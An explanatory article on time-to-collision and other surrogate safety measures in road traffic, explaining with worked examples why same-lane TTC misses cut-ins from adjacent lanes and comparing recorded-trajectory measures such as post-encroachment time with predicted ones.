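# Time-to-collision and cut-ins: why same-lane measures miss vehicles from adjacent lanes, and how recorded-trajectory and predicted-trajectory measures compare

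## What time-to-collision measures and where it came from

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles collide if both keep their present speed and path. Traffic engineers use it to judge how dangerous an encounter was, and designers of collision warning systems use it to decide when the alarm should sound. It is the best-known surrogate safety measure, a type of measure that is computed from vehicle motion and serves as a proxy for crash risk even when no crash occurs. Traffic safety researchers often call these measures "conflict indicators", and engineers of automated vehicles often call them "criticality metrics", as *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) notes.

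Analysts nearly always compute TTC only along the road, between a vehicle and the one ahead in the same lane. This measure, called lane-bound TTC, is weak for cut-ins, in which a vehicle moves from an adjacent lane into the space ahead of the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose risk the analyst is computing). Lane-bound TTC does not include the other vehicle until it enters the ego vehicle's lane.

### Why researchers count conflicts instead of crashes

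The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) put the national total at more than 6 million police-reported crashes a year, but crashes are rare at any one junction, which makes its risk hard to estimate. Yearly crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If each junction in a set has an expected 100 crashes over some period, the standard deviation is 10, and about 95 percent of them will have between 80 and 120, which is a usable estimate. But one group of 84 junctions without traffic lights averaged about 4 crashes a year, so 100 crashes would take 25 years, during which traffic and the road would both have changed. Three years of records would yield 12 crashes on average, and junctions with the same underlying risk could have anywhere from 5 to 19.

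Noise in crash counts causes practical harm because agencies tend to repair the places with the most crashes, and some of those places were merely unlucky. A junction that has 16 crashes in three years, against a true rate of 4 a year, will on average have 12 in the next three years even if nobody changes it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The agency illustrates it with a consultant who sprinkles "safety water" on the worst junctions and then advertises the improvement.

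In the late 1960s, researchers at the General Motors laboratories began counting traffic conflicts, which are more frequent than crashes. A traffic conflict is an observable situation in which two or more road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding unless one of them changes speed or direction. Field observers stood at junctions and noted hard braking and swerving, so the counts depended a good deal on their judgement. The Federal Highway Administration study found about 20,000 conflicts for each crash. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, reports that early Swedish work at an urban junction put the probability of a crash per conflict on the order of 1 in 100,000. The two projects identified conflicts differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but at either rate an engineer could observe enough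 conflicts in days or weeks.

Near-crashes are further up the scale. The usual definition comes from the 100-Car study, a naturalistic driving study, which records ordinary drivers in instrumented cars over months or years. It defines a near-crash as an event in which only a rapid manoeuvre, with braking, steering or acceleration close to the vehicle's limit, prevented a crash. Other researchers use the term "near miss" and identify these events numerically. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a hierarchy of ordinary interactions, conflicts and near misses, where a near miss is usually a conflict whose surrogate measure crosses a threshold. The two definitions can select different events because the first depends on what the driver did and the second on where the vehicles were heading.

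This approach assumes that conflicts are related to crashes. In 1982, the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer expressed expected crashes as the number of conflicts times the probability that a conflict becomes a crash. If that probability varies between kinds of conflict, a raw count of conflicts can mislead. Davis and colleagues cite early comparisons in which crashes rose with conflicts in some cases, fell in others and showed no relation elsewhere. One remedy is to count only the severe conflicts, which requires a scale for grading severity.

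### Hayward's definition and the formula

*Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed a scale with time as the unit. It defined time-to-collision (TTC) as the time two vehicles need to collide "if they continue at their present speed and on the same path", as quoted in *New Algorithms for Computing the Time-to-Collision in Freeway Traffic Simulation Models* (Hou, List and Guo, 2014). Hayward plotted TTC through an encounter. It falls as the vehicles approach, reaches a minimum once a driver brakes or steers, and rises again. He used the minimum to measure how close the encounter came to a crash.

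For one vehicle following another, the calculation is a single division:

$$
TTC = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s - l}{v - v_0}, & v > v_0 \\ \infty, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $s$ is the distance from the front of the follower to the front of the leader, $l$ is the length of the leader, $v$ is the follower's speed, and $v_0$ is the leader's speed. The numerator is therefore the gap between the bumpers, and the denominator is the closing speed.

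Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind another doing 20 m/s (72 km/h). The fronts of the two cars are 45 m apart and the leader is 5 m long, so the gap is 40 m. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so TTC is 4 seconds. If neither driver changes speed, TTC falls to 3 seconds after one second. If the follower slows to 20 m/s, the closing speed drops to zero and TTC becomes infinite.

When two vehicles travel at the same speed, TTC is infinite however short the gap is, so two cars travelling nose to tail at 30 m/s with 3 m between them have an infinite TTC despite being clearly unsafe. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani, 2022) lists this as one of two major shortcomings of the conventional measure. The other is the same-lane assumption. Hayward's wording does not strictly impose it, since two vehicles can be on colliding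 paths without sharing a lane. It comes from the usual calculation, in which, as Hou and colleagues explain, vehicles stay in their lane until their positions overlap, so position and speed can be single numbers measured along the road. The *hia-gat* paper (2026), which presents a neural network that predicts conflicts on freeways, still computes TTC only for a follower and leader in the same lane and uses a separate measure for sideswipes.

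The same TTC can also occur in quite different situations. To avoid a collision, the follower must lose the closing speed within the gap, which requires a constant deceleration of at least the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. In the example that is 10 / (2 × 4), or 1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking. A car doing 30 m/s towards a stationary queue 120 m away also has a TTC of 4 seconds, but its driver needs 3.75 m/s², which passengers would notice. Swedish researchers encountered this problem when they took their method from city junctions to rural ones. They had graded a conflict by its TTC at the moment a road user began to evade, but Davis and colleagues report that the researchers eventually used the ratio of TTC to closing speed instead.

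### Thresholds, false alarms, misses and lead time

TTC is a time in seconds, so someone has to choose the threshold below which an encounter counts as a conflict or a warning sounds.

The usual time-to-collision threshold for counting a conflict is 1.5 seconds. The first Swedish studies used it to define a serious conflict, and the field experiments in *Traffic Conflicts for Road User Safety Studies* supported it as a reasonable index of hazard. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008) is the manual for software that searches the output of traffic simulations for vehicles on a collision course. The software uses 1.5 seconds by default, but users can change it. Some studies use a scheme, described by the U.S. Department of Transportation, that rates conflicts as high severity below 0.5 seconds, medium up to 1.0 and low up to 1.5.

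Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety*, give the 1.5-second rule as an example of engineering judgement and looked for the TTC at which drivers start to behave differently. They fitted a model with one routine and one defensive driving style to recorded roundabout traffic, and found that the shift towards the defensive style was steepest at a TTC of about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. Roundabout traffic is slow, so this range may not carry over to motorways.

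Raising the threshold reduces misses, which are dangerous encounters that go unflagged, but adds false alarms, which are flags on encounters that were not dangerous. In tests of *PRISA* (2026), a framework for assessing junctions with roadside lidar (laser ranging), every site averaged less than one flagged conflict per frame of data at a threshold of 1.5 seconds. At 2.5 seconds, two of the junctions averaged 1.03 and 1.13 per frame, too many for the threshold to be picking out only unusual events. The researchers attributed these averages to several pairs of vehicles being below the threshold at once.

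Warning systems use much longer values. In *Time-to-collision en anti-bots systemen* ("Time-to-collision and collision avoidance systems"), Van der Horst and Hogema drew on studies of driving in fog and judged 4.5 to 5 seconds most suitable. A longer threshold gives more lead time, which is the time between a warning and the impact or closest approach. Suppose the two cars from the earlier example are closing at 10 m/s and the driver takes one second to react. With a 1.5-second threshold, the warning comes at a gap of 15 m and the driver starts braking at 5 m. Avoiding contact then requires a deceleration of 10 m/s², about the limit of a car on a dry road. With a 5-second threshold, the driver starts braking at 40 m and needs only 1.25 m/s².

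A TTC threshold that works well for counting conflicts is nearly useless for a warning, and one that suits a warning would count far too many events as conflicts. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones and Hansman, 2007) calls the tradeoff between time to respond and unnecessary alerts fundamental. *Het effect van anti-bots systemen op bestuurdersgedrag en op de verkeersveiligheid* (Janssen, 1989), a Dutch study of how anti-collision systems affect driver behaviour and road safety, had already concluded that every conceivable criterion for triggering a warning produces false alarms, but that a TTC criterion fits natural driving best.

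No single threshold solves this problem, because the errors change with the traffic. *Minimising Missed and False Alarms*, a study of forward collision warning, describes TTC-based warnings that often miss potential collisions in congestion and go off needlessly during lane changes and parking. A long threshold also doesn't guarantee a long lead time. If the follower and leader travel at the same speed and the leader brakes hard, TTC drops abruptly from infinity to a small value, and the driver has only that much time left. When speeds hold steady, the threshold is only an upper limit on the warning time a driver receives.

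### Three classes of measure, by the motion they require

Many measures have followed TTC, and several can register a car that is still in the next lane. Reviewers classify them differently. In *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation*, Abdel-Aty, Wang and colleagues (2023) divide time-based measures into those that predict from the current state and those that describe a finished interaction. Salah and colleagues classify measures by when their value becomes known, and set apart the anticipatory ones, which can support a warning within the same event. For cut-ins, it helps to divide the predictive measures further by the source of the predicted path.

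A recorded-trajectory measure is based on motion that has already happened. The standard example is post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) notes that PET requires no assumption about speed or direction. Analysts measure it directly from the recorded trajectories, so its value is unknown until the second vehicle arrives, which is too late to warn either driver.

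An extrapolated-trajectory measure needs only the vehicles' present positions and velocities and a fixed rule for projecting them forward. Examples are ordinary TTC, which assumes constant speed in a single lane, and 2D-TTC, which extrapolates motion both along and across the road. A car can compute such a measure many times a second from its own sensors. The result is only as accurate as the rule's assumptions, and drivers do not keep to constant speed and direction for long.

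A forecast-trajectory measure replaces the fixed rule with a probabilistic or learned model of what road users will do. *HERMES* (2026), a model for predicting conflicts at signalised junctions, cites a 2025 proposal by Lin and colleagues that uses deep learning to estimate when vehicles will arrive in a lane-level conflict zone and calculates TTC from those estimates. A forecast can in principle include a lane change that has not yet begun, but the model's errors affect the measure, and the model needs training data.

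A measure's name does not always show whether it uses recorded or predicted trajectories. PET has a predicted version, which an analyst computes from projected paths before either vehicle reaches the spot, and the prediction method can affect the result. In *PRISA*, a vehicle still in the conflict zone at the end of the prediction horizon can receive a predicted PET of zero by definition. TTC becomes partly a recorded measure when an analyst summarises a whole encounter. Hayward's minimum TTC, for example, is known only after the value has started to rise again. Time-exposed TTC, which is how long the value stayed below a threshold, and time-integrated TTC, which also counts how far below it went, are partly recorded measures too.

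### The loose use of "trajectory-based"

Papers on these measures often use the term "trajectory-based", but its meaning varies. Guo and colleagues apply it to a group of earlier two-dimensional measures, and object that these need complete recorded trajectories and so cannot estimate risk in real time. They propose their own 2D-TTC, which uses predicted trajectories, to solve this problem. Abdel-Aty and colleagues define a trajectory more broadly, as any sequence of points or boxes that gives a vehicle's position over time. In that sense, every measure computed from traffic video is trajectory-based, including lane-bound TTC.

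The narrow sense of "trajectory-based" does not fit all the work to which Guo and colleagues apply the term. One of their examples is the paper by Hou and colleagues, whose algorithms take each vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration at the current step of a traffic simulation and project them forward until two shapes touch. This extrapolation does not require a finished record. A "trajectory-based" measure may therefore be one that can be computed only after the event or one that a car could compute while driving, depending on its inputs.

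## Why same-lane time-to-collision shows no risk before a cut-in

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s in the middle of its lane. A car in the next lane drives at 25 m/s, with its rear bumper 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. Its driver has not noticed the ego vehicle and is drifting towards the ego lane at 1 m/s. Both cars are 4.8 m long and 1.8 m wide. The lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other car starts in the middle of its lane, so their centres are 3.5 m apart sideways.

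The drift speed is realistic. Arsule and Shinde (2026), in *A Minimal-Input Framework for Cut-In Detection and Pair-Specific Risk Analysis*, extracted 10,023 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways, and the cars cutting in had a median peak sideways speed of about 0.9 m/s.

If neither driver reacts, the cars collide after 4 seconds. The ego vehicle closes the 20 m gap at 5 m/s, and in that time the other car moves 4 m sideways, which puts it squarely in the way. Lane-bound TTC gives no sign of this for almost half of those 4 seconds:

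| Time (s) | Gap ahead (m) | Sideways distance between centres (m) | Time left before impact (s) | Lane-bound TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3.5 | 4 | infinite |
| 1 | 15 | 2.5 | 3 | infinite |
| 1.7 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | infinite |
| 1.75 | 11.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The lane line is 1.75 m from the ego vehicle's centre, so the other car's centre reaches it after 1.75 seconds. Until then the ego vehicle has no leader, and TTC is infinite. Once the other car's centre crosses the line, that car becomes the leader, 11.25 m ahead with a closing speed of 5 m/s, and TTC is 2.25 seconds. Neither car changes speed or direction at that moment. TTC changes only because the calculation now assigns the other car to the ego vehicle's lane.

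The first finite value follows from a subtraction:

$$
TTC_{first} = \frac{g}{\Delta v} - \frac{y}{u}
$$

Here $g$ is the gap at the start, $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $y$ is the distance from the other car's centre to the lane line, and $u$ is that car's sideways speed. The first term is the time to impact when the drift begins (4 seconds), and the second is the warning time lost to the lane test (1.75 seconds).

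The lost warning time matters more at higher closing speeds. A driver who gets a warning at 4 seconds and takes one second to react starts braking with 15 m left and needs a deceleration of only 0.8 m/s². With the warning at 2.25 seconds, 6.25 m remain and the driver needs 2 m/s², which is still moderate braking. But if the other car drives at 20 m/s instead of 25, the impact comes after 2 seconds, and lane-bound TTC drops from infinity to 0.25 seconds, which is too short for any driver to react.

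The delay affects conflict counts less. With the usual threshold of 1.5 seconds, an analyst would still record the original example as a conflict, because the car is well inside the ego lane by the time TTC falls that far. But the count misses near-crashes in which a driver evades before the car crosses the lane line. If the driver of the 20 m/s car swerves back after 1.7 seconds, with the bumpers 3 m apart, lane-bound TTC stays infinite and the analyst doesn't count the near-crash.

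### How a car comes to count as being in the lane

To calculate time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, one must first decide which vehicle is the leader. This is easy with recorded traffic. Arsule and Shinde assign each vehicle to a lane by its sideways position between the lane markings, sort the vehicles in each lane by their position along the road, and take the next one ahead as the leader. They define the start of a cut-in as the first video frame in which the car that changed lanes is directly ahead of its new follower.

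They also know afterwards which car cut in, so they can look back at what it was doing before. Their model used the four seconds before the cut-in began to predict whether the follower would end up with less than 0.7 seconds of headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed). It scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the earlier motion carries information about the risk, at least when a cut-in is certain to follow, though a driver or a car on the road doesn't have that certainty.

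Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set time gap to the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking both start by picking one target, in real time, from everything the sensors detect. *Path Assignment Techniques For Vehicle Tracking* (Altendorfer and Wirkert, 2017) describes the common method. Software estimates the car's future path from its wheel speeds, its rate of turn, the lane markings and other cues, then selects the nearest object in that path.

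The path estimate is noisy, and the noise grows with distance. At 30 m/s, an error of half a degree per second in the measured turn rate shifts the predicted path by 6 cm at 20 m ahead, but by about 1.75 m, or half a lane, at 110 m ahead. Engineers can smooth the estimate over time, but Altendorfer and Wirkert point out that smoothing may make the system slower to pick up or drop a target during a lane change.

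They propose smoothing the lane assignment. Their filter keeps a probability for each of five positions: the car's own path, the paths immediately to its left and right, and anything further out on either side. It assumes that vehicles mostly stay in their lanes, but it can raise the probability of a lane change if the vehicle has sideways speed or its indicator is on. The software assigns the median position if its probability is high enough, and otherwise assigns no lane. With a single accurate measurement, the car's own path becomes the more likely position when the other car's centre crosses the line, as in the example. Earlier measurements tend to delay this switch, and the allowance for sideways speed brings it forward.

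The first TTC value depends on the switching point, which the analyst chooses. If a car counts as soon as its near side touches the line, the lane-bound TTC in the example starts after 0.85 seconds, with a value of 3.15 seconds. If the whole car must be across, it starts after 2.65 seconds, with a value of 1.35 seconds, which is already below the usual conflict threshold. Two analysts using the same formula and recording could therefore report first values that differ by 1.8 seconds.

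Widening the path can also give an earlier reading. *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level* describes a cruise control algorithm that lays a band over the predicted path and follows the nearest object inside it. With a band 5 m wide, the car in the example would count as in the path after 1 second, at a TTC of 3 seconds. However, any car driving steadily 1 m off the centre of its own lane would also count, although it would pass with 0.7 m to spare.

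Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios*, modelled how late assignment of a new leader affects a car under adaptive cruise control. During the sensing delay, the simulated car keeps regulating its distance to the old leader, so it can even accelerate towards the car that has just cut in. The researchers took the control settings from data on commercial systems and assumed that the car brakes as hard as it can once it senses the car that cut in. Collision risk rose most when the car cutting in was slower than the follower and cut in aggressively.

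In numerical experiments, reacting 0.6 seconds earlier reduced the collision risk by 91 percent in highly adverse scenarios, and 2 seconds of anticipation kept the car safe in aggressive cut-ins despite the sensing delay. The size of the reduction depends on the scenarios the researchers chose. Both times are of the same order of magnitude as the 1.75 seconds lost to the lane test in the example.

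### Why removing the lane test fails

The obvious fix is to compute TTC along the road for every vehicle ahead, in any lane. In the example, this gives the correct TTC, 4 seconds, from the start.

If the other driver instead stays in the next lane, the speeds and the gap are the same as before, so the calculated time-to-collision is again 4 seconds, but the ego vehicle passes with 1.7 m between the sides of the two cars. A warning set to 4 seconds sounds in both cases. If the next lane has a slower vehicle every 50 m, the ego vehicle overtakes one every 10 seconds and gets an alarm each time.

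A shorter threshold doesn't help. During any ordinary overtaking manoeuvre, the gap along the road shrinks to zero as the ego vehicle draws level, so TTC passes through every value down to zero. A 1.5-second threshold would only delay the alarms, and most of the conflicts counted this way would still be ordinary overtaking.

Drivers react badly to false alarms of this kind. In a field test published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, drivers widely accepted adaptive cruise control, but their acceptance of forward collision warning was mixed because of false alarms. Acceptance did not depend significantly on how often the alerts sounded.

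The dangerous car and the harmless one differ only in their sideways motion, which a calculation along the road leaves out. The lane test uses sideways position instead. Position changes only after sideways motion begins, so the test removes the false alarms but reacts late. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) therefore uses 2D-TTC, which includes the sideways speeds directly.

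### Cars side by side

The formula fails differently when the other car is alongside, because it was made for a follower and a leader, and here there is neither. If the other car is level with the ego vehicle, travels at the same speed of 30 m/s and still drifts at 1 m/s, the distance between the two fronts is zero, and subtracting the car's length gives a "gap" of −4.8 m. The closing speed along the road is also zero.

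The sides of the cars start 1.7 m apart, so they touch after 1.7 seconds, 0.05 seconds before the other car's centre would reach the lane line. Lane-bound TTC is therefore infinite at impact. Whenever the ego vehicle keeps to the middle of its lane, the crash comes before the other car is assigned to that lane, because two cars of this width touch when their centres are 1.8 m apart and the line is only 1.75 m from the ego vehicle's centre.

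Long vehicles spend more time alongside, which makes the problem worse. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, simulated a tractor with a semitrailer cutting in on a car. In one run, the lorry began to move over at 15.5 seconds and the semitrailer struck the side of the car at 18 seconds. Conventional TTC indicated a collision at first, but it was infinite from about 16.4 seconds until the impact. In a simulated roundabout, where the semitrailer swung into the next lane and hit the car, conventional TTC never indicated a collision. Their conventional formula contains no lane test, so better lane assignment would not have fixed either case.

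### The second blind spot: no closing speed

Even with correct lane assignment, the formula gives an infinite TTC when the follower is no faster than its leader, which is common in cut-ins. Arsule and Shinde found a finite TTC in only 3,606 of their 10,023 cut-ins (36 percent) during the first two seconds after the car that cut in became the new leader. In the rest, that car was at least as fast as the car behind it, as one would expect of drivers who have just overtaken and are moving back.

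Many of these cut-ins are harmless, but in 2,018 of them the follower's headway fell below 0.7 seconds. TTC was infinite throughout those two seconds in 1,589 of these cases, nearly four in five.

The danger in such a case is that the new leader brakes. Suppose the car cuts in 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle, with both travelling at 30 m/s. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego driver brakes equally hard one second later, the gap is 7 m and the closing speed 6 m/s when the ego vehicle starts to slow. The cars collide 2.2 seconds after the leader starts braking.

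Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, turned this "what if" into a measure. The data came from drone recordings of an expressway weaving section in Nanjing, where traffic merges and leaves over a short stretch. They contain 745,540 car-following frames, each recording one vehicle and its leader at one instant. In 51.2 percent of the frames, TTC was infinite because the follower was not faster than the leader.

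Laughter's measure assumes that the leader brakes at once and that the follower keeps its current acceleration through its reaction time before braking. It then finds the smallest gap that would result. With $g_0$ as the present gap and $s_{min}$ as the smallest projected one, the risk score is

$$
R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{s_{min}}{g_0}\right)
$$

and it is capped at 1, which means contact. A follower that is speeding up scores higher than one that is easing off at the same gap and speed, a difference that TTC cannot register. In the main setting, both cars brake at 6 m/s² and the reaction time is one second. Among the frames without closing speed, 98.8 percent had a score above zero, the median was 0.485, and 7.6 percent ended in a projected collision.

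The 51.2 percent is a plain count, so it is stronger evidence than the 98.8 percent, which mostly reflects the assumptions behind it. Steady traffic should produce a figure of about half, because a follower that roughly matches its leader's speed will be slightly slower about half the time. The 51.2 percent therefore does not mean that half of all driving is dangerous. The 98.8 percent is high because, when two cars at equal speed brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the follower's speed times its reaction time. That is about 12 m at the median speed in these data, so nearly every frame must score above zero.

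The share of projected collisions depends even more on the assumptions. Laughter varied the two braking rates and the reaction time over 27 combinations. Among frames that TTC rated safe, the share projected to end in a collision ranged from 0.3 to 66.4 percent, with a median near 15 percent.

A simulation gave the idea some support. Laughter placed a follower that reacts to its leader behind a car that braked on command, and compared runs with similar gaps and the same braking. At gaps of 12 to 20 m, the collision rate rose from 22 to 60 percent as the follower's closing acceleration increased. The measure underestimated the overall collision rate, predicting contact in 16.5 percent of the runs when it occurred in 30.2 percent, because the simulated follower braked more gently than the formula assumes. The recordings contain no crashes to check the scores against. The measure also covers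 only motion along the road, so it would not capture the risk from the drifting car in the next lane.

### How far one-dimensional TTC strays in simulation

Both blind spots come from simplifying how cars move. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* measures the resulting error by comparing one-dimensional TTC with a three-dimensional measure that projects each vehicle forward using a physical model of steering, wheel torque, drag and road gradient. The researchers simulated two low-speed encounters and tracked both measures until the collision.

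In the first encounter, one car follows another that drives at a constant 5 m/s. The follower starts at 6 m/s, with its centre 20 m behind the leader's, and accelerates under constant wheel torque. One-dimensional TTC is initially 17.38 seconds, but the cars collide after 6.22 seconds. Sideways motion doesn't cause this error, because both cars are in the same lane. TTC is calculated as if the initial closing speed of 1 m/s stayed constant. A gentle constant acceleration of about 0.6 m/s² would be enough to explain the difference.

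In the second encounter, two cars drive side by side at 5 m/s with their centres 8 m apart, and one steers towards the other. Here the researchers calculated TTC by dividing the sideways gap by the sideways speed, instead of using the lengthwise values. This gives 20.18 seconds when the true value is 4.66 seconds, because the formula assumes a constant sideways speed while the steering car turns more and more sharply inwards. The paper's headline error of 300 percent for TTC values above 1.5 seconds comes from this case. Lane-bound TTC would have been even less accurate, since it is infinite for two cars side by side at the same speed.

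The errors shrink as the collision approaches. Around the 1.5-second threshold, they were a little over 0.25 seconds in the first encounter and 0.2 in the second, and the researchers put the error below that threshold at about 20 percent. An analyst who counts conflicts under 1.5 seconds would therefore miscount some borderline cases, a much smaller problem than one would expect from the 300 percent figure.

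No human driver took part in either encounter. The "true" value is the collision time that the three-dimensional model gives when steering and wheel torque stay constant, so the model's assumption is correct by construction. The researchers acknowledge this. They knew of no public dataset that records steering angle and wheel torque, and they thought the true value of risk would be hard to define even with such data.

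Real drivers don't hold the steering wheel still for five seconds during a lane change. They steer towards the new lane and then straighten up, because a car that kept turning inwards would cross the road. The large errors at long times therefore show how quickly two sets of assumptions diverge, but not which set better predicts a human driver. The small errors near the collision are more believable because a driver has little time left to do anything else. The experiment used two hand-made encounters, so it can't show how often errors of either size occur in traffic.

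### The case for lane-bound TTC

Lane-bound TTC has lasted partly because it needs only a gap and a closing speed, both of which a radar measures directly. The two-dimensional measures of Behera and colleagues also need other inputs, including the other vehicle's heading and dimensions, which a car has to estimate from cameras or laser ranging or look up. For the version that includes acceleration, they had to smooth a noisy signal, which delayed it by about a quarter of a second. Checking whether a vehicle is in the same lane requires an estimate of the path ahead, but a car with adaptive cruise control already computes one.

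Conventional TTC also works well for the crashes it was designed to predict. In a rear-end crash with a car already in the lane, the lane test makes no difference and sideways motion hardly matters. When Behera and colleagues simulated a rear-end collision with the lorry, conventional TTC gave about the same values as the two-dimensional measures. In the last 2 seconds, the predictions were close to the actual time of impact.

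TTC flags few cut-ins, and most of those are tight. At a threshold of 1.5 seconds, it flagged 10 of Arsule and Shinde's 10,023 cut-ins, and the follower's headway was below 0.7 seconds in all 10. At 5 seconds it flagged 156, of which 99 had headway that short. Headway doesn't directly measure danger, so the flagged cut-ins were not necessarily dangerous. The 1.5-second threshold also flagged only 10 of the 2,018 cut-ins with short headway.

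A designer can defend that trade-off in a warning system. A missed cut-in warning leaves the driver no worse off than without the system, but false alarms may lead the driver to ignore real ones. This defence assumes that the driver is watching the next lane, which nobody is doing in a car that drives itself.

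## Measures read from recorded trajectories

A video of the whole encounter shows both cars' positions at every instant, so an analyst can pick a spot that both cars drove over and measure the time between their arrivals there. The analyst doesn't have to decide when the drifting car became the leader or guess where it was heading.

### Post-encroachment time, step by step

That separation is post-encroachment time (PET), which comes from fieldwork in Canada. According to *Experience with Traffic Conflicts in Canada*, researchers tried counting brake lights in several cities in 1972 and 1973, then looked for a definition of a conflict that would track accidents more closely. Teams of three or four observers recorded six types of conflict and timed PET for every event. The evaluation, which ran from 1978 to 1981, was largely inconclusive because the samples, especially of accidents, were too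 small. Later authors cite Allen, Shin and Cooper's *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* (1978) for the measure.

To compute PET, the analyst marks a conflict area, a patch of road that both vehicles use. The analyst then notes when the first vehicle's rear leaves the patch and when the second vehicle's front enters it, and subtracts:

$$
PET = t_{entry,2} - t_{exit,1}
$$

The car that drifts in from the next lane at 25 m/s starts 20 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s. If the ego driver starts braking at 2.5 m/s² after one second, the ego vehicle slows to 25 m/s two seconds later, and the gap settles at 10 m. From then on, whenever the other car's rear bumper leaves a point on the road, the ego vehicle is 10 m behind that point and covers the distance in 0.4 seconds at 25 m/s, so PET is 0.4 seconds.

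The *Post Encroachment Time (PET)* entry in Criticality Metrics, an online catalogue of measures for automated driving, lists thresholds of 1 and 1.5 seconds for a critical encounter and classes values above 2 seconds as normal. Once a cut-in has settled, PET equals the headway, so it also covers cases that TTC misses because there is no closing speed.

PET depends a little on where the analyst puts the conflict area. *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway* (Mullakkal Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) draws an "encroachment line" across the road where the lane changer's path crosses the lane marking. In the example, the other car's centre crosses the marking after 1.75 seconds, and PET at that line is 0.43 seconds.

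Which vehicle comes second matters more. *hia-gat* divides each motorway lane into cells 5 feet (1.5 m) long. Once a vehicle has held its new lane for a full second, the method looks up which vehicle last occupied each cell and takes the smallest time gap. This compares the lane changer with the car that went before it. In a cut-in the ego vehicle comes after the lane changer, so in the example this procedure would give the time gap between the other car and whatever was ahead of it, and no value for the ego vehicle. Measuring the cut-in risk requires pairing the lane changer with its new follower instead.

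### Adding up risk over an episode

PET gives one number per encounter, and so does Hayward's minimum TTC. Neither shows how long the danger lasted. Minderhoud and Bovy (2001), in *Extended time-to-collision measures for road traffic safety assessment*, proposed two totals that do, computed from trajectories over a stretch of road and a period of time. With $\tau$ as the threshold, time-exposed TTC (TET) and time-integrated TTC (TIT) are

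$$
TET = \int_{TTC(t) \le \tau} dt, \qquad TIT = \int_{TTC(t) \le \tau} \big(\tau - TTC(t)\big)\, dt
$$

TET measures how long TTC stays below a threshold, in seconds. TIT also counts how far below the threshold TTC falls, so its unit is seconds squared. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds. One driver follows at a TTC of 1 second for 2 seconds, while another is below the threshold for only 0.2 seconds and reaches a minimum of 1 second. Both have the same minimum TTC, but TET is 2 seconds for the first driver and 0.2 seconds for the second, and TIT is 1 second squared for the first and at most 0.1 for the second.

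If TTC is calculated only between vehicles in the same lane, both totals have the same restriction. In the version of the example where nobody reacts, the cars are less than 3 seconds from impact for 3 seconds, but TTC becomes finite only when 2.25 seconds remain, so TET with a 3-second threshold is 2.25 seconds. TET is zero for two cars that collide side by side at equal speed.

The totals also grow with the length of the recording. Criticality Metrics suggests dividing them by the duration, and notes that the same idea works for any measure with a threshold. For example, an analyst could add up the time spent below a 2D-TTC threshold.

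### What a recording is good for

Because PET is measured rather than predicted, it reflects what drivers actually did, including unusual lane changes and ones abandoned halfway. It therefore suits comparisons between places, or of the same place before and after a change, where results aren't needed within seconds.

Minderhoud and Bovy designed their totals to compare a road as it is with the same road when a new system is in use. They tried the method on designs for intelligent cruise control and found some more dangerous than having no system. They also suggested changing the threshold when the systems under test are advanced and behave safely, but studies that use different thresholds are harder to compare.

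Drones have made trajectories much easier to record. Salah and colleagues describe a swarm of drones that filmed two signalised junctions in Manchester to measure TTC and PET. They also describe a study of mixed traffic that does not keep to lanes at 23 roundabouts in India, which also computed TET and TIT. Drones can fly only for short periods, so continuous monitoring relies on roadside cameras and laser scanners. These can keep a rolling count of low PET values, which a traffic engineer or the signal controller can use to adjust the next signal cycle.

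*Modelling the Relationship Between Post Encroachment Time and Signal Timings* (2022) reports about 9,000 PET values below 1 second in drone footage, 62,000 below 2 seconds and 193,000 below 5 seconds. Each pair of vehicles was sampled three times a second for as long as the second vehicle remained in the conflict zone, so one slow pair can be counted as many conflicts. The researchers also keep the smallest value for each pair, which is better for comparing sites.

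### What a recording cannot do

In the example, PET cannot be measured until the ego vehicle reaches the encroachment line, about 2.3 seconds after the drift begins. By then, its driver has been braking for 1.3 seconds.

Some versions measure when the first vehicle leaves the conflict area and predict when the second will arrive. The warning they give lasts only from the departure to the arrival, which is the PET. An encounter with a PET of 0.4 seconds therefore allows 0.4 seconds of warning, and a more dangerous one allows less.

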